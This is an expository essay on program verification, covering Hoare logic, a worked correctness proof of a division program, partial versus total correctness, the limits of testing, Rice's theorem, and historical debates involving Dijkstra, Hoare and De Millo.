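# Programming as a mathematical activity: what a proof of correctness guarantees, and what it could guarantee about advanced machines

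## What it means to prove a program correct

Program verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by checking its results on some examples. A proof starts from the program's text, and its conclusion covers every possible run. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held in 1973 that this makes programming a mathematical activity. Engineers have since extended such proofs from textbook exercises to compilers and operating systems, and some researchers now hope for comparable guarantees about advanced AI systems. The value of such a guarantee depends on exactly what the proof establishes, which is easiest to see by working through an example.

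### Programs and specifications

For the purposes of a proof, a program is a list of instructions that change the values of variables. A variable is a named place that holds a value, and the *state* is what every variable holds at a given moment. If a program has only the variables q and r, then "q is 0 and r is 17" is a complete state. The instruction r := r − 5, called an assignment, subtracts 5 from the old value of r and stores the result in r, so that state becomes "q is 0 and r is 12".

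Seen from outside, a program relates the states before it runs to the states after. In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) define a program as a mathematical object built from one relation and one set. They then derive dozens of theorems about programming from ordinary set theory, without adding any axioms.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, written apart from the program itself. Writing one takes care, because it is easy to leave out a requirement. When Foley and Hoare proved the sorting program Quicksort correct in 1971, they required the output to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the input, as Apt and Olderog recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019). Without the second requirement, a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would satisfy the specification.

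Most specifications have two parts. The *precondition* is what is assumed to be true before the program runs, and the *postcondition* is what must be true when it ends. For whole-number division, the precondition could be that the dividend is not negative and the divisor is positive. The postcondition would be that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the dividend, and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than the divisor.

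A program is *correct* with respect to a specification if every run that the specification covers gives a result that the specification allows. Correctness has no meaning without a specification, and the same program can be correct for one specification and wrong for another. Given −3 and 5, the division program proved below returns quotient 0 and remainder −3. This is not an error under the specification just given, because the precondition rules out negative dividends. A user who needs negative dividends needs a different specification, and no proof about the old one will show that.

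### Why trying examples is not enough

A *test* is a single run of a program on a chosen input, followed by a check of the result. In *Correct by construction*, van Emden (2018) admits to accepting an early version of Quicksort in 1968, after many trips to the computer room, because it had correctly sorted a list of thirty-six items, the most that would fit on one line of printer paper. Thirty-six different items can be arranged in about 3.7 × 10^41 orders, and a single run checks only one of them.

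Arithmetic is a cleaner example. A circuit or routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) did the same calculation for the 27-bit multiplier in his university's computer and got more than 10,000 years. With faster hardware running a billion tests a second, that multiplier would take about seven months. But each bit added to both inputs quadruples the number of pairs, and a 64-bit multiplier has 37 more bits in each input.

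Testers choose inputs that are likely to expose errors, such as zero, the largest number, and others that have caused trouble before. This finds many errors, but the program may still fail on a class of inputs that nobody thought of. No number of successful runs can rule this out while the program is treated as a black box. The alternative is to examine the code and reason about how it works.

### Hoare triples and their rules

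In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that most of this reasoning still uses. In its modern form a *Hoare triple* is

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program and P and Q are assertions, that is, statements about the variables that are true or false in any given state. The triple means: if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. So {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple. The triple {x ≥ 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is false, because a run that starts with x = 0 ends with x = −1.

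Four rules are enough for a simple language of assignments, sequences and loops:

```
Assignment    {Q with e in place of x}  x := e  {Q}

Sequence      from  {P} C1 {R}  and  {R} C2 {Q}
              infer {P} C1; C2 {Q}

Consequence   from  {P} C {Q},  where P' implies P and Q implies Q',
              infer {P'} C {Q'}

Loop          from  {P and B} C {P}
              infer {P} while B do C {P and not B}
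```

The assignment rule works backwards, from what must be true after an assignment to what must be true before it. Suppose x ≤ 10 must be true after x := x + 1. Replacing x with x + 1 in that statement gives x + 1 ≤ 10, which must be true beforehand. The simpler forward rule, "after x := e, x equals e", fails when e contains x, since after x := x + 1 it would give x = x + 1. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd had published a sound forward rule two years before Hoare, but it has to name the old value of x and carry that name through the rest of the proof, which Hoare's substitution avoids.

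In the sequence rule, the middle assertion R is the postcondition of the first piece of the program and the precondition of the second. Once a triple has been proved, the consequence rule allows a stronger precondition, which must imply the original, or a weaker postcondition, which the original must imply. Proving these implications requires ordinary mathematics.

The most important rule is the one for loops. A loop "while B do C" tests the condition B before each pass and runs C as long as B is true. The assertion P in the rule is an *invariant*, which means it holds before the loop and after each pass. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, gives a small example in which x starts at 0 and the program runs "while x < 10 do x := x + 1". The statement 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 is true at the start, and each pass keeps it true because x < 10 when the pass begins. When the loop stops, x < 10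 is false and the invariant still holds, so x is 10.

Mathematical induction justifies the rule. If P is true at the start and no pass can make it false, then P is true after any number of passes, including zero. An argument about a single pass therefore covers a loop whether it runs three times or a trillion times.

### A full proof: division by repeated subtraction

The following program divides a by b. It subtracts b from a as often as it can and counts the subtractions.

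```
q := 0;
r := a;
while r >= b do
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1
```

All the values are whole numbers, and the program may read a and b but not change them. The precondition is a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition is a = q·b + r with 0 ≤ r < b. This postcondition allows exactly one answer for each a and b. If two answers met it, their remainders would differ by a multiple of b. Both remainders lie between 0 and b − 1, so they would be equal, and so would the quotients.

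For 17 divided by 5, the values develop like this:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The quotient and the remainder both change on every pass, while q·5 + r stays at 17. A person dealing seventeen coins into piles of five would see the same thing: the coins in the piles and the coins still in hand always add up to seventeen. This is the invariant to use, along with the fact that r never drops below zero:

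a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0

Three things remain to prove.

*The invariant holds when the loop begins.* Working backwards with the assignment rule, we need a = q·b + a and a ≥ 0 before r := a, and a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0 before q := 0. The last equation is true for any a and b, and a ≥ 0 is part of the precondition.

*Each pass preserves the invariant.* Assume that the invariant holds and that r ≥ b, since the loop makes another pass only if r ≥ b. The invariant must also hold after the pass. Working backward through q := q + 1 turns this requirement into a = (q + 1)·b + r and r ≥ 0. Working backward through r := r − b then turns it into a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0. This simplifies to a = q·b + r and r ≥ b, which both follow from the assumptions.

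*The invariant yields the postcondition when the loop stops.* By the loop rule, the invariant is then true and r ≥ b is false. So a = q·b + r, r ≥ 0 and r < b, as the postcondition requires.

The invariant is false in the middle of a pass. After the first subtraction in the example, r is already 12 while q is still 0, and 0·5 + 12 is not 17. The rule requires only that the invariant be true again by the end of the pass.

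The proof holds for all of the infinitely many pairs a and b that meet the precondition, not just for 17 and 5. It assumes exact arithmetic, but integers in a real machine have a largest value. This causes no problem here because q and r always stay between 0 and a, so they fit in the machine if a does. Other programs can produce values too large for the machine even when their inputs fit.

Hoare's 1969 paper proves nearly the same program correct in twelve lines, each listed with the rule or lemma that justifies it. He wrote that the proof, like all formal proofs, was "excessively tedious", and he expected better notation to shorten such proofs.

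### Partial and total correctness

The proof so far has not used the assumption b > 0. If b is 0, the test r ≥ 0 is true, so the program subtracts 0 from r, adds 1 to q, and tests again. Since r never changes, this repeats forever. Yet every step of the proof still holds, and the invariant a = q·0 + r is true on every pass. The conclusion is about the state in which the loop stops, which the program never reaches.

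The proof establishes *partial correctness*, which means that if the program ends, its result is right. *Total correctness* means that the program also ends, from every state that satisfies the precondition. A loop that does nothing forever is partially correct for every specification, including one whose postcondition is 0 = 1. Hoare's rules prove only partial correctness, as he pointed out. The theorem about division in his paper places no condition on the divisor, so it formally covers division by zero, where it is true only because the program never ends.

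A loop must end if some whole-number quantity gets smaller on every pass and cannot go below zero. In the division program, *r* is such a quantity. Since *b* is a positive whole number, each pass lowers *r* by at least 1, and the invariant keeps *r* at 0 or above. The loop can therefore make at most *a* passes. The argument needs *b* > 0 to be true on every pass, not only at the start, so Apt and Olderog add it to the invariant. This condition stays true because the program never changes *b*.

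No method of this kind can succeed for every program, because no general procedure can decide which programs end, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Some useful programs should not be guaranteed to end. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, gives the example of a mechanical search for a proof, which may run forever if no proof exists but would find fewer proofs if it were forced to stop.

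A program that is proved to end may still take a long time. With a = 10^18 and b = 1, the program above makes 10^18 passes, which takes over thirty years at a billion passes a second. Dijkstra proved the correctness of a much faster program for the same task, an example he owed to his colleague N. G. de Bruijn. It doubles the divisor until it exceeds the dividend, then halves it back to its original value, doubling q after each halving. Whenever the current divisor fits into r, the program subtracts it from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 and 5, the divisor grows through 10 to 20. At 10 the program subtracts, leaving r = 7 and q = 1. At 5, q doubles to 2, and another subtraction leaves r = 2 and q = 3. The invariant is a = q·dd + r, which is the old one with the current divisor dd in place of b. For 10^18 and 1, this program needs about 120 passes. Both programs meet the same specification, but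 only the second is practical for inputs like these.

Apt and Olderog report the main results about the rules themselves. The rules are sound, meaning that whatever one proves with them is true, so long as the facts of arithmetic used along the way are true. They cannot prove every true triple, because the consequence rule draws on arithmetic and no proof system captures all the truths of arithmetic. The computer scientist Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that this is in a sense the only obstacle. If one may use any true arithmetical statement without proof, and the language of assertions is rich enough to express what holds at each point in the program, then the rules suffice for every true partial-correctness triple about programs of this simple kind. The hard part of a proof, in theory and in practice, is finding the invariants.

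### Where the method came from

Turing presented most of this on 24 June 1949 in a talk, "Checking a large routine", at the opening conference for EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. The printed version contained several errors, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected one only in 1984.

In a text that Leroy largely reproduces, Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. Given only five four-digit numbers and their total, a checker has to check the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, the job splits into small pieces that can be checked in any order. Turing proposed that programmers similarly write down assertions about the states the machine passes through, so that the checker can confirm them one at a time.

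His example was a routine that used two nested loops to compute factorials by repeated addition. He also asked for a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. He gave it as an infinite ordinal number for mathematicians and, in what he called a "less highbrow form", as an ordinary integer for everyone else. He remarked that the same quantity could be used to estimate the running time.

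The idea was not taken up immediately. In the early 1960s the American computer scientist John McCarthy argued that programmers should stop debugging and instead prepare proofs for a computer to check. His 1985 note *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* compared debugging to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". In 1966 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur verified a short program using assertions he called snapshots, but he gave no formal rules for reasoning with them.

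In 1967, Floyd set out rules for proving programs correct, crediting the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He attached an assertion to each arrow of a program's flowchart and worked out, for each box, what one must prove to guarantee that if the assertion going in is true, the assertion coming out is also true. His proofs of termination, like Turing's, relied on a quantity "which cannot decrease indefinitely". His last example was division by repeated subtraction.

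Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to the text of programs. Hoare (2009) later recalled in *Retrospective* that he had wanted axioms for programming like those Euclid introduced for measuring land. He wanted them strong enough for programmers to take responsibility for the correctness of their work, but weak enough to leave the builders of different machines some freedom. Working on text also lets the proof follow the structure of the program piece by piece, and the same style of rule extends to things that fit badly into a flowchart, such as procedures that call themselves.

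### Proofs that machines find and check

A proof by Hoare's rules is mostly long, dull calculation, in which people make mistakes. Floyd had already seen that a machine could help. If the programmer supplies assertions at the entrances and one for each innermost loop, the machine can work out the rest and try to prove that they fit together. Robert Boyer and J Moore, in their survey *Program Verification*, credit Floyd's student James King with the first such system. They write that most of its successors have two main parts: a generator that turns an annotated program into a list of mathematical statements, and a prover that tries to prove them.

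Dafny, Verus and SPARK work this way today. Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications, Verus handles programs written in Rust, and SPARK handles a restricted form of Ada. The programmer writes the precondition, the postcondition and the invariants. The tool derives statements much like the three proved above and passes them to an *automatic solver*, a program that looks for values that would make a statement false. If the solver can show that none exist, the statement holds.

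If a programmer had typed r > b instead of r ≥ b in the division program, the test with 17 and 5 would still succeed, since the remainders 17, 12 and 7 are all greater than 5 and the loop stops at 2 as before. A solver would find the error at the exit from the loop. With a = 5, b = 5, q = 0 and r = 5, the invariant is true and the loop stops, but the remainder is not less than the divisor, so the program wrongly gives 5 divided by 5 as 0, remainder 5.

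Solvers can also fail to reach an answer. The division proof multiplies one variable by another, and no algorithm can settle every statement about whole numbers that involves such products. When a solver fails, a person has to help, usually by adding assertions that break the step into smaller ones.

In *proof assistants* such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person writes the proof in a formal language, often with a good deal of automation, and the software checks it. A small part of the software, called the *kernel*, decides whether each step is valid. For example, a kernel will accept the inference from "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4" to "12 is even", but it will reject the inference from "every multiple of 4 is even" and "6 is even" to "6 is a multiple of 4". A mistake in the software that searches for proofs does no harm, because the kernel rejects bad proofs.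 But a mistake in the kernel could let a bad proof through, and kernels have had mistakes. Meyer and Weber used Isabelle to check all the theorems in their set-theoretic account of programming.

A person no longer has to write the proof. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which language models write the specification from a request in plain English, then the program, then the proof that the program meets the specification. A tool such as Lean, Rocq, Dafny or Verus checks the proof. The statement to be proved has the form that Hoare gave it: for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the postcondition Q is true of x and the output y that the program computes from x. The checker rejects a faulty proof, and the model can try again. There is no comparable check for the specification, so a program can be proved correct against a specification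 that does not match the request.

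## Dijkstra's argument that programs should be proved

Proving programs correct takes work, and almost no professional programmers did it in the early 1970s. Dijkstra made the best-known case for it in *Programming as a discipline of mathematical nature*, a short essay dated 23 May 1973. He lists three characteristics of most mathematical work, without trying to define mathematics. Its assertions are unusually precise, they are general and often cover infinitely many cases, and the reasoning behind them justifies unusually high confidence. Dijkstra considers any activity that shows all three to a strong degree mathematical, whatever its subject. He then argues that programming needs all three, and that the confidence has to come from proof because testing cannot supply it.

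### Precision and generality

A computer carries out its instructions exactly, even when they are wrong. Dijkstra defends this behavior against beginners who blame the machine for lacking common sense. He argues that nobody could build anything large on a machine that picked the most plausible reading of each instruction. Programmers therefore have to be as exact as mathematicians.

A program stands for every computation it could produce on any input, so a statement about the program is a statement about all of them. Dijkstra had argued in an earlier lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, that this generality matters even though most of those computations will never take place. His example was the 27-bit multiplier from the previous section. In its working life it would perform only a tiny fraction of the multiplications it was built for, and strictly its owners needed only those to be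 right. But a programmer who writes x·y is thinking of variables, not particular numbers, and this is safe only if the multiplier is right for every pair.

### The p^N argument

Dijkstra gives two reasons why confidence in programs should be very high. First, society relies on programs in air traffic control, banking and hospitals. Second, a large program consists of many parts. If each of its N parts is correct with probability p, he writes, the probability P that the whole program is correct is something like p^N.

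| Probability that one part is right | 1,000 parts | 10,000 parts | 100,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each tenfold growth in the program demands a tenfold cut in the error rate of its parts, just to stay in the same place. For a nine-in-ten chance that a program of 10,000 parts is free of errors, programmers may get only about one part in 95,000 wrong. (The same multiplication applies to a machine that rewrites itself many times, with N counting the rewrites.)

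Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in different parts of a program are independent, and they probably are not. The nearest evidence comes from research on making software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The experiment compared versions of a whole program, not parts of one, so it does not test the assumption behind p^N. But it makes independence a poor default assumption for errors that come from human reasoning.

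Dependence can change the result enormously. Suppose half of all projects get every part right, and the other half get each part right with probability 0.998. The average is still 0.999, but a program of 10,000 parts now has an even chance of being entirely correct, compared with one chance in 22,000 in the table. The less reliable projects each have only about two chances in a billion, so they still need the better way of making parts that Dijkstra was recommending. The chance of a correct program can also be lower than the table shows, because parts that each meet their own specification may not fit together.

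A bigger problem is that Dijkstra's conclusion does not follow. He writes that it is vain to hope that the parts together "will work at all" when P, the probability that the program contains no error at all, is near zero. But a program with a mistake in a rarely used part may work for years before anyone runs that part. The p^N argument gives good reason to expect errors in every large program that people write in the ordinary way, but we cannot use it to work out how much those errors will matter.

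### How much testing can show

Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason is that the cases one can try are a negligible fraction of the possible ones. This is a weaker reason for distrusting tests altogether than it seems, because tests can still show that failures are rare. Pollsters also question a negligible fraction of voters, and they do not need a much bigger sample for a bigger country. Similarly, if a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^38. This estimate applies to actual use only if the tester draws inputs with the same probabilities as they occur there.

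But some systems need failures to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, put the traditional requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for missions of one to ten hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). A program that fails at a rate of once per 10^9 hours therefore has a 37% chance of running for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. Even a failure-free test of that length would be only modest evidence that the rate is that low, and 95% confidence would require a test three times as long.

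Butler and Finelli's main example is a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. The expected test then lasts more than a million years, or 114,155 years with ten copies running in parallel. Ten copies that ran for a year without failing would support a claim of about one failure per 29,000 hours.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit in 1993 by asking what a failure-free run should lead one to believe. If every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds for the next thousand, and even odds for the next billion require a billion hours already observed without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called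 the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In an experiment whose data they reused, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 corrections, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Voting among several versions of a program doesn't avoid the long testing either. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, two would fail together on only three inputs in 10^12. Without independence, the three could be no safer than one, and confirming independence at such low rates takes as long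 as testing the system directly.

Systems that seldom have to act but that testers can run quickly are an exception, because the expected test time is proportional to the number of inputs per mission. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. At the same speed, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years, and a system with one a month needs 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer over each input, which removes much of the gain, and that the exception does not cover flight control. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

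None of this shows that proof succeeds where testing fails. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could establish whether formal verification achieves a failure rate of 10^-9 either, because someone would have to observe the verified programs for just as long. The argument for proof has to be that, unlike testing, it lets programmers examine why a program gives right answers without waiting for a wrong one.

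### Letting the program and the proof grow together

By 1973 the proposal to prove programs had already disappointed many people. At first, programs couldn't be proved because programming languages had no axioms. After Floyd and Hoare supplied the rules, people tried them on existing programs, but the proofs were "so long, hairy and clumsy, that they failed to convince". In a later talk, *Programming: from craft to scientific discipline*, Dijkstra recalled that he too had found the early proofs so repellent that he publicly declared such techniques "were not my cup of tea".

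Dijkstra came to think that the ugliness of the early proofs was avoidable. The early provers had few theorems and went back to the axioms every time. They worked with flowcharts, in which control can jump from anywhere to anywhere. They also mixed up facts about the programming language with facts about the program's subject. A proof about a program that analyses sentences, for example, needs a theory of the grammar, which can be worked out separately. Above all, they worked in the wrong order, starting from whatever program they were given and then looking for a proof. Two programs can meet the same specification and differ greatly in how hard they are to prove correct. Dijkstra concluded that finding a program for a given proof is "almost trivial", while finding a proof for a given program may be very hard.

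The division program from the previous section shows what he meant. The postcondition is a = q·b + r with 0 ≤ r < b. Setting q to 0 and r to a makes every part of it true except possibly r < b. The programmer can therefore keep a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 as the invariant and repeat the loop until r < b. This means the loop's test is r ≥ b, and the programmer doesn't have to guess between that and r > b. Each pass must make r smaller. Subtracting b does that without making r negative, and q must then increase by 1 to keep the equation true. This completes both the program and the proof of its partial correctness.

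Such care matters more when several programs run at once, because their steps can interleave in far too many orders to test. In Dijkstra's example, from *On the Interplay Between Mathematics and Programming*, a philosopher sits at each point of a network, and no two neighbours may eat at the same time. When philosophers get hungry, they draw an arrow to every neighbour who is already hungry or eating. They start to eat only when no arrow points away from them, and when they finish they erase all the arrows at their own point. Two neighbours who are both hungry or eating therefore always have an arrow between them, and someone who is eating never has an outgoing arrow. If two neighbours were eating at once, the arrow between them would be outgoing for one of them, which is impossible. This proof covers every network and every order of events. Dijkstra added the arrows and the hungry state,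 which were not in the original problem, so that there would be a proof.

In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) claimed that a programmer who writes the proof along with the program will produce both with less effort than the program alone would have taken. He had no measurements, and he admitted that he might be the chief victim of his own propaganda. He later tried the method on a larger program, which recognises simple arithmetic expressions, and described the result in *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*. The code was 39 lines long. The document justifying it ran to 19 typed pages, nearly 11 of them only about the grammar of the expressions, and took him several weeks of hard work. That is hard to reconcile with his claim about effort, though he thought the program clearly better than the one he had written for the same task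 three years earlier.

These proportions did not alarm Dijkstra, whose essays about programs, formal or not, had always been about ten times as long as the code. For people who maintained 100,000 lines and shuddered at a million lines of documentation, he conjectured that programs reach that size because 100,000 lines is about as much formal text as their makers think they can manage. With formal methods, he suggested, the total would stay the same and the program would shrink to 10,000 lines. He wrote that he had not the slightest indication that this was wrong, but the only evidence he offered for it was his own small experiments.

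In the 1970 paper he also answered people who said that proofs are impractical because nobody knows exactly what a real program has to do. He thought they were confusing "exact" with "complete". A customer may not have decided everything, but some broad requirements are already definite, and the upper levels of a program can be proved to meet those before the details are decided. This is a fair reply about missing requirements, but it does not help when a definite requirement is mistaken.

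Dijkstra did not promise in the 1973 essay that any of this would be easy. He wrote that a computation may last an hour while its smallest steps take about a microsecond, a ratio of more than a billion, and he knew of no other field where a single technology has to span so wide a range. Programmers cope by working in levels, and at each level they treat the one below as a set of finished units. They have to invent concepts for each level and a notation that keeps the formulas short. He thought the usual mathematical education gave little practice in inventing either.

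### Programs by calculation

Hoare went further than Dijkstra. In his 1969 paper, he called programming "an exact science", because deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal everything the program will do. In *Mathematics of Programming* he compared constructing a program to solving a differential equation. The programmer derives the program from its specification by insight, calculation and proof, using algebraic laws as simple as those of elementary arithmetic.

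Such laws exist. For instance, if both branches of a choice end with the same step, the programmer may move that step to after the choice, much as ac + bc equals (a + b)c. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner developed rules of this kind into the refinement calculus, in which specifications and programs belong to one language. The programmer starts with a pure specification and replaces it piece by piece until only executable instructions remain. Morgan compares the result to the solution of an equation, which has to satisfy the original statement and should let anyone read off the answer without further work. Meyer and Weber also use a single concept for specifications and programs, and they define correctness with the subset relation of set theory. Their theorems include the classic laws of programming, which earlier authors had taken as axioms.

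Calculation still requires ideas, and Hoare listed insight first. The laws guarantee that each step is sound, but they do not determine which step to take. People often solve a differential equation by guessing the form of the answer and checking that it fits. The derivation of the division program relied on such a guess, which was to drop r < b and keep the rest as the invariant. A different invariant would have led to the faster program that doubles the divisor.

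Hoare had also described proof as, technically, a completely reliable way of ensuring that programs are correct. In *Mathematical checking of programs*, a message to an online forum on computer risks, Henry Spencer (1986) objected that people had found many errors in the small programs published as examples of proven correctness. He said he would not fly in an airliner whose software came from a team that made such claims, but he agreed that proof is useful for finding errors and that writing down loop invariants is good mental discipline.

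### Does Rice's theorem defeat the project?

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out program proving. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it divides whole numbers correctly, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

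To prove this, suppose that some program G has the property and that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If the endless program has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Take any program M and any input x, and build a new program that first runs M on x, throws away the result, and then runs G on its own input. If M stops on x, the new program computes exactly what G computes, so it has the property. If M never stops on x, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could decide whether any program has the property could therefore also decide whether M stops on x, and Turing had shown that no procedure can do that for every M and x.

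The theorem does not strictly apply to a computer with finite memory, because a procedure could follow the computer through all its states. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so checking them all is impractical.

The theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any finished program is correct. Dijkstra had given up on finding one for his own reasons. In *On the reliability of programs* he says that he is looking for a subclass of "intellectually manageable programs" that people can understand without excessive reasoning, rather than for ways to establish the correctness of arbitrary programs. The theorem does not prevent someone from building a program together with a formal proof, which a machine can check without having to find it.

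Any reliable automatic check must reject some good programs or sometimes fail to answer. Programmers accept this every day. Many languages require each variable to have a declared type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects programs that could store the wrong type. If x is a whole number, a typical compiler will reject "if 1 = 1 then x := 3 else x := 'three'", although the faulty branch can never run. The programmer rewrites the line and loses nothing of value. The correctness of some programs also depends on deep mathematics. For example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes will run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. But railway signalling software does not have to be written so that its correctness depends on such mathematics.

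The theorem matters most to someone who receives a large program that others wrote without considering proof. No procedure is guaranteed to settle whether such a program is correct, and most software is of this kind.

### Reliability without proof

Large software was useful, although hardly any of it had been formally proved. If every step of Dijkstra's argument had been right, such software should have been close to useless. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, wrote that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code and took in thousands of updates a year. Software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had traced to dependence on computers.

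Hoare cites crude estimates of one to ten errors per thousand lines in professionally written programs. At that rate, a system of ten million lines contains 10,000 to 100,000 errors, so the probability P that it is entirely correct is indistinguishable from zero, as Dijkstra calculated. Yet the system works, and Hoare suggests that the parts of a large system adapt to one another over the years until the whole is more reliable than any of them. Dijkstra's formula p^N would lead one to expect the whole to be less reliable than its parts.

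Hoare offers several explanations for how software became reliable without proof. Managers require reviews from the start of a project, when mistakes are cheapest to fix. Good test programmes check the people and methods that produced the code as much as the code itself, so a failed test leads to changes in how the team works. Debugging succeeds because bugs seem to come in two kinds, those that cause errors early and those that hardly ever do, and testers and early users soon find the first kind. Many of the second kind can remain. If users of a mature system report a hundred new errors a year, and each is of a kind that would recur about once in five thousand years, the system holds about half a million such errors. Correcting every one reported would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by a fifth, and Hoare thought it sensible to leave many of them alone.

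Engineers also design programs to tolerate errors. The programs check for cases that should be impossible, ignore suspicious messages, and restart so quickly that nobody notices. Programs that scan a system's tables and reset implausible entries have raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. A telephone exchange can drop a call now and then, but Hoare would not recommend the same approach for air traffic control. His paper uses the word "operator" only once, in the phrase "operator error", whereas *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), on the blog Surfing Complexity, adds that human operators help explain the reliability because they keep these systems running.

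Hoare credited research on proof with persuading programmers to stop using jumps, adopt strict types, and hide the inner workings of one module from the others. Jonathan Bowen notes in slides on Hoare's career that, thirty years after Hoare's 1969 paper, programmers also widely used its assertions, but for testing and debugging rather than for proof. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a weaker claim than Dijkstra's that proof was "the only way out".

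Twenty-two years after Hoare's paper, John D. Cook observed in *Software quality* (2018) that Hoare's question could be asked again, since systems had grown far larger. Hoare's figure of one occurrence in five thousand years, however, assumes that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker looks for the input that triggers the error and then uses it every day, so a bug that ordinary users would never meet can be the most dangerous one in the system. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, his reply to Hoare, the computer scientist John Regehr described an industry stuck with releasing software and patching it while others buy and sell ways to break it. He knew of no better way out than full formal verification of security properties.

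Hoare had also advised researchers to concentrate on proving the parts of large systems that coordinate simultaneous activities, share out resources, or recover from partial failures. Errors in these parts depend on exact timing, so they can go undetected by tests for years and then cause a failure that costs millions.

Regehr conceded that the mainstream had not adopted correctness proofs at all, and that producing them for real software was still "almost unbelievably difficult". He wrote this before language models could do much of that work.

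## Whether a long formal proof deserves belief

A formal proof that a large program is correct may be far longer than the program, and it could contain a mistake of its own. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to believe such a proof, and that program verification was therefore "bound to fail". Like Dijkstra, they compared programming to mathematics, but they thought that the people who wanted to prove programs correct had misunderstood how mathematics works.

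### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Mathematicians often publish proofs that turn out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who studied the same object and got contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. A third group later got the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to think further.

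On this view, publishing a proof only begins to persuade people, and the rest depends on what other mathematicians do with it. According to the conference version, they read, referee and review the proof, discuss it, put it into their own words, generalise it, use it, and connect it with other theorems. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and mathematicians now know more than fifty, so a mistake in one of them would no longer threaten the theorem. When Paul Cohen announced his results in set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed the proofs, which used a radically new technique called forcing. Others restated forcing in algebraic terms and found new uses for it. By 1976 half the papers in a random sample from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* relied on it.

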